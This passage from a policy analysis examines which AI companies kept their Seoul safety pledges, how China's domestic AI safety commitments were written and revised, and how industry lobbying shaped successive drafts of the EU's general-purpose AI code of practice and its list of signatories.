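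Mistral could make the same excuse, but the announcement said that each company would publish a framework, and Mistral signed on those terms. It was also not new to the subject, having taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies in July 2026 and said that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models. Mistral's reason for not publishing could be that attitude, a shortage of staff, or the lack of any penalty. Inflection had not published a framework either, though it was one of the original seven companies at the White House.

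The Future of Life Institute reports that four companies that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the METR archive dates to February 2026, retreated from pausing, and the institute has asked the company to reverse that change. *Silent Revision* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could still achieve.

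The Seoul promise to stop makes no exception for competition, so on a strict reading, a company would break it by releasing a model above its own threshold because a rival had done so. But signatories set the thresholds themselves and may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company in that position could raise its threshold, publish its reasons and release the model.

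## Chinese and Gulf developers: signatories abroad, authors at home

Five of the twenty Seoul signatories come from China or the Gulf: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. There is no public evidence that any of them changed the Seoul wording. The three Chinese companies also signed domestic commitments in December 2024, and they might have had more influence over those.

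### Zhipu, the only Chinese company in May 2024

Tsinghua University researchers founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in Beijing in 2019. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw that the text needed support from the other leading AI power. He does not name the companies, though Zhipu was presumably one of them, and he does not say whether any saw a draft. His account suggests that the organisers already had a plan by then, which would have left Zhipu less room to influence it.

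Under the Seoul text, signatories should seek advice on their risk thresholds from "home governments", a phrase that might have been meant for a company like Zhipu. The idea has no close match in the earlier American and British policies. It spares Chinese companies from having to consult London or Washington, but it also spares American companies from having to consult Beijing, and British officials could have thought of it without any company's help.

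Zhipu has not published a safety framework. In the Future of Life Institute's mid-2026 survey, the company said it had no official framework "yet", but also that it had a written policy of notifying a regulator when a model exceeds the risk level that bars deployment under its own framework. Both answers can be true if Zhipu has an unpublished framework. In December 2025 the institute had reported that the company was developing a plan for existential risks. By June 2026 Zhipu had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control, but it said the field was changing too fast to publish one.

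Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has gone further in public than his company. He signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the survey signed it.

Zhipu might argue, as Mistral could, that its models are not advanced enough for the Seoul promises to apply. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that Zhipu's June 2026 model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but only about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That would excuse Zhipu from testing GLM-5.2 against a threshold, but it is a weaker excuse for having no framework. The test results are also a reason to want a framework, because GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that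 involved building working cyberattacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

### MiniMax and 01.AI, three days before Paris

MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, which others had written, in February 2025, three days before the deadline for publishing a framework. MiniMax is backed by Alibaba and Tencent, according to MLex, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded 01.AI. There is no public account of why either company signed or who invited it, and the UK technology ministry did not answer MLex's questions. Both had signed the Chinese commitments two months earlier, so the Seoul text would have contained few surprises. Chinese institutions were also about to launch a national AI safety body at the Paris summit, and two more Chinese signatories would have helped the launch. The British government would have welcomed them too, so either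 side could have proposed that the companies sign.

### G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

The two Abu Dhabi signatories followed up on their pledges differently. G42 published a safety framework in February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) called it the culmination of the company's Seoul pledge. G42 said the framework set capability thresholds, deployment safeguards and independent governance. METR found all the central elements in it, which puts G42 ahead of Amazon and Nvidia on that measure.

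The same article in The National says G42 also made a pledge under the Bletchley Declaration, but the signatories were governments, including the UAE's, rather than companies. The mistake is easy to make because G42's chairman was also the UAE's national security adviser.

G42 had its own commercial reasons to look dependable to the US government. In April 2024, five weeks before the Seoul summit, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's Brad Smith joined G42's board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances on the secure and responsible use of AI. G42 had therefore accepted conditions on how it handled the technology before it signed the Seoul text, which required little more of it and suited the same strategy. Microsoft or US officials may have encouraged G42 to sign, but there is no public evidence that they did, or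 that G42 saw a draft.

The Technology Innovation Institute is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, so its choices can hardly be separated from state policy. In February 2024 it committed $300 million to a new foundation for open-source AI, built around its Falcon models (Technology Innovation Institute, 2024). Its chief executive, Ray O. Johnson, later told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi had focused from the outset on research that was "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". Publishing Falcon's weights serves state policy because it spreads an Emirati model abroad and gives the UAE a reputation in AI that renting American models would not.

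The Seoul text's security clause protects only unreleased weights, so it did not restrict this policy. The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) reported both the institute's commitment to open models and its promise not to deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce. Those commitments could conflict, because nobody can withdraw a published model if its risks turn out to exceed the threshold. A safety framework would have to explain how the institute judges those risks before release, but METR's list of late 2025 includes no framework from the institute.

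### None of three, eight of twenty

The conference version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published in June 2026, reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish a framework and that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. METR's list shows that the eight include the three Chinese companies, along with the Technology Innovation Institute, Mistral, Inflection, IBM and Samsung.

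These are still the best counts for late 2026. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in mid-2026 that Zhipu and Mistral had published no framework, but its survey did not cover the other six. No source records a framework from any of them since METR's count, so the totals have probably not changed. A company could have published one in Chinese without the trackers noticing.

The three Chinese companies had a model to copy after July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a framework for Chinese developers to adapt. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risks, much as the Seoul text requires.

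The companies may have seen little need for a framework of their own. Since August 2023, Chinese regulators have required providers of public chatbots and similar services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that already answers to a regulator may see publishing a framework as an extra risk with no benefit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized this sort of deference as "complete passivity". The state's tests also focus on content and information security, so they are a poor substitute for thresholds on weapons or loss of control.

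### Why DeepSeek and four others are missing

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Moonshot never signed the Seoul commitments. No public record shows that any of them was invited or declined to sign. The Future of Life Institute marks DeepSeek and Alibaba as "not signed" and gives no reason.

Singer describes the organisers approaching Chinese companies, in the plural, so they probably did not ignore all of them except Zhipu. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent would have been obvious choices. DeepSeek might not have been, since it was little known outside China in May 2024. But obscurity does not explain why DeepSeek didn't join the list in February 2025, when Nvidia did, because DeepSeek's new model had just shaken Nvidia's share price.

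All three Chinese companies that signed abroad were startups. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax, so they probably didn't object strongly to the text. Perhaps a large company needs clearer approval from Beijing before it signs a document that foreign governments wrote. That would fit with Singer's observation that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before it joins the international one. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI followed that order, but Zhipu signed abroad first, and Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek signed only at home.

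The companies may also have disliked the content. Singer suggests that Chinese officials could see red lines as too restrictive at a time when they wanted AI to help the economy. It is unknown whether any company turned down the Seoul text for that reason.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Seventeen companies were the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business and all three Chinese companies on the current Seoul list. An English translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu. Moonshot is absent here too.

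| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Red-team before each release or update; test large models on reasoning and in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Limits | Set thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risks below them | Set "realistic safety risk baselines"; no promise to stop |
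| Open-source models | No separate rule; weight security applies only before release | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |
| Data | Nothing on training data | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt operational data; protect trade secrets and users' files |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit; share more detail with governments "as appropriate" | Disclose safety measures, and each model's abilities, suitable uses, limits and risks; no framework and no deadline |

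Singer thinks the Chinese text was probably drawn directly from the Seoul one, because the two are so similar, sometimes word for word. They are most alike in the older promises. The White House text of July 2023 already included promises to tell the public about a model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses, and to build AI to help with society's problems. Some of the language that seven American companies accepted that summer had therefore reached Huawei and China Mobile by the end of 2024, probably through the Seoul text.

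The part that was new at Seoul is mostly missing. A "baseline" could be a threshold, but the Chinese phrase is closer to "baselines that meet practical needs", and nothing happens when a model crosses one. Suppose MiniMax found that a new open-weight model could take over a power station's controls. If that was above its Seoul threshold and no safeguard would survive a download, it could not release the model. Under the Chinese commitments it would have to test the model, take appropriate measures and inform the public about the risk, and it could then publish the weights. (Since MiniMax has not published a threshold, outsiders could not catch it breaking the Seoul promise either.)

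The Chinese text is more demanding on everyday security. It covers poisoned training data, leaks of customers' files and regular attempts to break into a company's own systems. Its clause on training data covers keeping the data accurate and safe, but does not require companies to reveal where it came from.

The open-source clause suits signatories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and 01.AI, which publish their models' weights. It treats open release as normal and lets the company decide which measures are appropriate. An open-weight developer would have been glad to write that clause, as would an official whose government saw open models as a national strength.

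### Who wrote the Chinese commitments

The evidence suggests that a state body was the main author, although the commitments are written in the companies' voice ("we solemnly launch"). Singer reports that the Alliance, an industry group, led the effort under the guidance of China's industry ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments, and its president is also the Alliance's secretary-general. Neither a draft nor a list of the companies that commented on one is public.

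The seventeen companies may well have had a say, since industry alliances exist to consult their members. But this is an inference, no better documented than the role of Amazon or Meta in the White House text. On this evidence, the companies were only signatories at home too. If they did influence the text, that could matter more than influence over the Seoul text would have. According to Singer, working groups of the Alliance drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

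A July 2025 revision made the companies' role harder to see. The new version, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the body launched in Paris. CAICT led the work again. The institutions named at the launch were CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another state research institute, and none of the seventeen companies was among them.

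CAICT presented two additions in the revision, a seventh commitment on international cooperation and a sentence on preventing misuse in high-risk settings. But the revision also removed a sentence on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, which was the only mention of AI escaping human control. The revision was evidently written with foreign readers in mind. In the English version, the commitments earn the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version refers simply to society's trust.

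Accounts of who signed it conflict. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts five new companies. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found DeepSeek conspicuously absent. An anonymous reader objected in a comment under their article that the second round was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were keeping the first commitments. The comment is weak evidence, but CAICT did say that disclosure and testing would be the next steps. Either way, DeepSeek's absence does not prove that it withdrew from the December commitments.

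CAICT also tests models, which gives the Chinese commitments a form of outside checking that the Seoul text lacks. In July 2025 it released safety results for fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. But most of the published results are anonymous, so a customer cannot find out which company made the high-risk models.

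Chinese companies' role as authors is better documented outside the commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a Chinese safety standard for generative AI that appears to list 01.AI and MiniMax among its drafting organisations. If so, both companies worked on a technical rule at home within about a year or two of signing a finished text abroad. They worked alongside phone makers, research institutes and part of the Ministry of Public Security, and the list does not show who wrote which requirement. Ant Group, which signed the Alliance commitments but not Seoul, jointly issued an initiative on open-source model safety in July 2025, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). Its partners included CAICT, a United Nations agency and the British Standards Institution.

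### What the signatures were worth

The hosts valued the Chinese and Gulf signatories from the first day. The UK government mentioned companies from China and the UAE in the second line of its summary, and named Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute before any others. It called the agreement a world first and said the signatories included representatives of "the world's two biggest AI powers". The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu, which according to Singer ranked third among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses. Three other Chinese figures, two academics and the head of Concordia AI, praised the text in the announcement, but they had no models for it to restrict.

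The Chinese companies' signatures still had some value. The organisers had good reason to want them, even on a finished text, because a promise to hold back dangerous models is worth less if it covers only one of the two countries that build the strongest ones. The signatures also gave outsiders commitments to measure the companies against, which is why they now track Zhipu's missing framework.

Signing may have given Zhipu some indirect influence at home. It was the only one of the seventeen Chinese companies that had already accepted the Seoul text, so it was well placed to explain it to the others. But the text was available online, so CAICT could have read it without Zhipu's help.

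The commercial benefits of signing are hard to find. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed, the US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping the Chinese military, which Zhipu denies. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong a year later at a valuation of about $7 billion, and by July 2026 it was worth about $65 billion. The Beijing municipal government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) attributes foreign investors' interest in Chinese developers to their open-source presence, performance and low costs, and does not list safety commitments among the reasons.

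G42 is the company most likely to have benefited from signing. It had to reassure its American investor, Microsoft, and two governments, and it used its framework to show that it had kept its word. But Microsoft invested before G42 signed the Seoul commitments, so signing cannot have won the investment.

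## The EU code of practice: who was in the room, what changed and who signed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025, and far more is public about its drafting than about that of any earlier text. Three drafts are available, some companies' requests have leaked or appear in a lobbying register, and the drafters explained many of their changes in notes to the second draft. Readers can therefore follow a clause from its first wording to its last and see which companies objected along the way.

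### A voluntary code with binding duties behind it

Unlike the earlier texts, the code has a binding law behind it, the EU AI Act. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, inform the companies that build on them and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test those models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

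The Act leaves open how much testing is enough and what a copyright policy should contain. The code supplies those details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as a bridge until the EU adopts technical standards.

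The other big difference is that thirteen experts wrote the code, rather than any company or government. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, selected them for expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Companies could request changes but not make them.

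### Who could speak to the drafters

Work on the code began in September 2024, and three drafts followed in November, December and March 2025. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

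About 1,000 participants could comment, Cynthia Kroet of Euronews reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. They met in plenary sessions and four working groups. Model providers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The third draft lists these workshops as part of the process.

The best account of what this meant in practice is an investigation published at the end of April 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics. It draws on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* puts the number of approved organisations at nearly 400. The figure of 1,000 probably counts people, or everyone who applied. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of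 a reported invitation list for the provider workshops. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Hugging Face, which had no visible part in the White House commitments. The European companies included Mistral and Finland's Silo AI.

The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops. The AI Office had promised them minutes, but the investigators' sources said it never sent any. In their own meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, so they showed agreement with emojis. Campaign groups had long wanted a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told them then that only minor changes were still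 possible.

At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, probably making up less than a tenth of the approved organisations. But the majority did not have more influence, because it could only vote on questions, while developers could explain their positions to the drafters in person.

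A Commission spokesperson denied favouring anyone, telling Euronews that all participants had used the same channels and had an equal chance to contribute. This is hard to reconcile with workshops that were open to only one kind of participant. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, telling the investigators that the arrangement could count as a compromise. The Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society, and the Commission did so while giving providers direct access. There was also a practical case for the workshops, because the drafters were writing testing rules for systems that only a few companies had built.

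The British think tank Chatham House reports in *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) that some participants applauded how inclusive the process was but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required a barrier. Speed favours large companies even when the rules are the same for everyone. Many campaign groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, while Google could send a 102-page paper to Germany's economics ministry on 15 January 2025, the closing date for comments on the second draft. Google Germany's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists that paper and five others on the code. National governments were worth lobbying because their representatives on the EU's AI Board had to approve the finished code.

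Access seems to have narrowed further at the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and shown the latest text only to them. They name neither the companies nor their sources in this opinion piece, but Nemitz had just retired as a director at the Commission, so he was in a position to know. The Commission's denial came about two months earlier and does not address this claim.

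The companies at the provider workshops were rule-makers because they saw dated drafts while the wording was open and had regular chances to ask for changes. Smaller companies among the approved organisations also saw the drafts and could answer the surveys, so they were rule-makers too, though with less chance of being heard. Far more companies had a documented chance to influence the code than to influence any earlier text in the series.

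### The consultants and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: Wavestone, a French consultancy; Intellera, an Italian one; and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers, according to the investigation. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's paying members include Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

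In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera both had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission's own tender had excluded contractors with conflicting interests (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious. He said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring, though he thought the arrangement could be a political problem. The contractors mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That work could matter more because, with more than 300 responses to a draft, whoever writes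 the summary has some influence over which objections the drafters notice, though nobody has shown that a summary was slanted.

### Three clauses through four versions

Three clauses that large providers wanted to weaken had different fates.

| Clause | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Large-scale illegal discrimination is a systemic risk | The same; every signatory must assess it | Moved to a list of risks for possible consideration | Not among the four mandatory risks; an example of other risks to consider |
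| Copyright checks on datasets | "Due diligence" on datasets from third parties | Obtain assurances, check that they are plausible, take samples if necessary | Reasonable efforts to learn how a third party collected the data | Deleted |
| Outside evaluation | Independent expert testing before deployment | Only for some risks, in two situations | Harder for a company to exempt itself | Required, with two exemptions |

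#### Discrimination

The second draft required the developer of a model with systemic risk to treat some kinds of discrimination as a systemic risk from the start. An example would be a model that thousands of employers use to sort job applications and that marks down older applicants. Campaigners wanted the clause to go further. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, had objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal" in the first draft, partly because discrimination against a small minority might never count as large-scale.

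Google and Microsoft asked EU governments, in confidential papers, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. The investigators found that the two companies used identical wording. The third draft of the code made that change, requiring a company to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. This leaves much of the judgment to the company.

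The investigators concluded that the two competitors had coordinated their positions and that their request had changed the text. The identical wording suggests a common source, though that could have been a trade association's template. The evidence for the second conclusion includes the earlier wording, the request and the later wording that matches it, but no confirmation from a drafter that the request caused the change.

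The drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker models can discriminate too. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls this reading too narrow and points out that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Both readings are defensible. Google and Microsoft may have suggested the narrow reading, or they may only have benefited after the drafters reached it independently.

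The providers also disagreed among themselves. In its comments on the third draft in *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face criticised the list of selected risks and hoped that regular updates would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns.

The final safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. This is a little firmer than the third draft but much weaker than the second.

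#### Copyright checks on datasets

AI developers often train models on text that others have collected. If a developer bought news articles from a data broker, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required it to make reasonable efforts to obtain assurances about copyright and lawful access, and to examine whether those assurances were plausible. If they were not good enough, the developer had to study the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

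On 17 February 2025, Google sent members of the Bundestag a one-page paper in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*, in which it objected that unclear due diligence checks on datasets would create a considerable liability risk. In the confidential papers that the investigators saw, Google and Microsoft similarly argued that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof".

In the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) narrowed the check to whether the third party's crawler had obeyed robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. The draft required reasonable efforts to find out, and looking at the third party's website or emailing the third party could be enough. The final code has no such measure, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in its comparison, *Mining the copyright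 chapter of the GPAI Code*.

The deletion was a clear win for the providers, and the dated request makes the connection easier to believe. As an odd result, a signatory that gets a news site's articles from a broker has no duty under the code to ask how the broker obtained them, while one that crawls the site itself must obey robots.txt. Copyright law still applies to both. The deletion also helps small and open-source developers, which often depend on public datasets and could hardly have afforded to check them. Google and Microsoft were therefore not the only companies with a reason to want it.

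The rest of the copyright chapter was not steadily weakened. The third draft still required signatories to prohibit copyright-infringing uses of a model in their terms and conditions. It also required "reasonable efforts" to limit infringing output, but this did not replace the ban, contrary to the investigation's claim. The draft weakened a different promise, to use best efforts to stop a model from memorising works so closely that it reproduces them.

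Several duties became stricter between the third draft and the final code, after the investigation had appeared. Slaughter and May found that the third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers away from piracy sites and "best efforts" to respect certain opt-out signals other than robots.txt, while the final code commits signatories to do both. Signatories must also deal with rightsholders' complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, whereas the third draft required only a way to submit them.

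#### Outside evaluation

According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. A closed-model developer would have had to let outsiders examine its most valuable product shortly before launch, and they might have found a reason to delay it.

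The second draft cut the duty back to two situations. A company needed outside assessors if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it looked for an assessor in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own staff and explain why.

The drafters wrote in their note that providers "in particular" worried about strict mandates while there were still few qualified assessors, and about a system in which a model would in effect need approval before release. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. The drafters explained that they had addressed the providers' concerns by limiting the cases in which an assessment was required, allowing companies to disagree with an assessor and making the report due only at the time of deployment. They did not name any company, but they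 did confirm that providers as a group had raised concerns and that the text was changed in response, which is the kind of confirmation missing for discrimination.

Providers could not keep everything they had gained. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found the third draft considerably weaker overall than the first, but welcomed that it made outside evaluation harder for companies to avoid. The final code still requires outside evaluation unless the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that meets the code's standard, or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

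Google had asked for much less. In its February paper, it complained of mandatory outside risk assessments "at every development step", which already overstated what the second draft required. The clause on outside assessments stayed in the code, and Google signed anyway.

The first exemption has a mixed effect on competition. A company that is catching up can use it if its model is close to one already known to be safe, while the company with the most capable new model has to bring in outsiders. But a leading developer can also use it for a minor upgrade to its own product, which it knows better than anyone else does.

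### What small and open-source developers gained and lost

The drafters wanted the code to be lighter for small companies and for those that publish their models' weights. In the second draft, they did this mostly by exempting such companies from performance indicators, which were specific measures of compliance such as a written list of the piracy sites that a company's crawler avoids. Small and medium-sized companies could skip many of the indicators in the copyright chapter. The third draft dropped the indicators for everyone. One of them would have given outside assessors access to a model within 30 days of asking, so large providers gained more from the change than startups did.

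Small companies also lost an exemption in the third draft. The second draft had excused them from letting rightsholders lodge complaints, but the third required every signatory to have a complaints procedure. It said only that the copyright duties should be in proportion to a company's size. Since the final code obliges signatories to act on complaints, this could be a real burden for a startup with at most one lawyer.

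Open-source developers have the clearest exemption, which comes from the Act rather than the code's drafters. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. An open-weight developer therefore does not qualify if its model is among the most powerful or its licence is not open enough. Meta's Llama licences restrict some uses, so the company might have been ineligible for both reasons.

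The second draft contained another provision that favoured open models. It required developers of closed models to give outside researchers secure access after release and to promise not to retaliate against them. Developers could also provide access by publishing the model under an open licence. In the copyright chapter, the rules for open-source developers became stricter. The third draft did not require them to prohibit infringing uses, because such a ban is hard to combine with a free licence. The final code requires them to alert users that these uses are prohibited, which they can do in a line of documentation.

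These are signs that the drafters had listened to open-weight developers, or at least thought about them. The drafters had written in the second draft that some duties might need adapting "where model weights are freely released". By contrast, the watermarking clause in the White House text took no account of how people use downloaded models.

In a statement on the final code to the privacy association IAPP, Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI Code of Practice* also quotes him as saying that "model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code." His assessment seems about right for the three clauses here.

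### Who signed and who left the list

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha also signed.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it could do because the drafters had divided the code into three separate chapters. Companies could not sign only part of the White House and Seoul texts. xAI still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements and, according to the Commission's page, will have to do so through "alternative adequate means".

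Of the twenty Seoul signatories, eight have signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed part of it, Meta refused, and the other ten are not on the list of signatories. Those ten include all five companies from China and the Gulf and both from South Korea. Some of them may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU, and so would have had no reason to sign.

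No Chinese developer has signed the code. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that have not. It is unknown why they did not sign or whether the AI Office invited them to the provider workshops.

The list has since become shorter. In April 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 28 names plus xAI. By September the same page had 21 plus xAI. Eight names had gone:

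- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

One company, AI Studio Delta, was new. Every well-known developer stayed.

The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures, and none of the eight companies has commented publicly. None is known for building large models, and the code is open only to providers of general-purpose AI models, so the AI Office may have checked the list and removed companies that did not qualify. Or the companies may have chosen to leave because the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, between the two versions of the list. A small firm that had signed to look responsible might have reconsidered once breaking its commitments could lead to an inspection. Removal seems more likely, since a company outside the scope of the rules would have had little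 to fear from them.

### What a signature changes

Under the Act, the Commission can now demand information from a general-purpose AI provider, evaluate its models and restrict their sale. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply whether or not the provider signed the code.

Signing changes how a company shows that it has complied. The European Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Suppose that Microsoft, which signed, and Meta, which did not, each release a model with systemic risk. Microsoft can give the AI Office a report that follows the code, and officials can compare the two. Meta has to design its own method and persuade officials, who have no agreed checklist for it, that it satisfies Article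 55. Nemitz and Oueslati expect this to take extensive work.

Signatories were also likely to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. When the code came out, the Commission said it would not reproach new signatories for failing to carry out every commitment at once and would treat them as acting in good faith. Slaughter and May noted that some commentators saw this as an incentive to sign. According to the preamble to the third draft, however, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

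Signing can also give a company some influence over the rules. The signatories' task force first met in January 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its members. The AI Office chairs it, and its subjects include guidance on applying the code, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*. Much of the code depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so a company that helps officials interpret them can still affect what the code requires in practice. AI Studio Delta, which joined the signatories in 2026, had to accept the existing wording but could in principle have a say in how it is interpreted. Meta gave up its place on the task force by not signing.

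### Meta's refusal

Meta had objected long before the text was final. In a confidential paper about the second draft, it called the code "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in the EU. Accounts differ on what Meta said about signing in February 2025. The investigators report that its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, while Nemitz and Oueslati say it announced outright that it would not sign.

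Meta confirmed on 18 July, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". In the statement, reported in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also cited European business leaders who had asked for more time.

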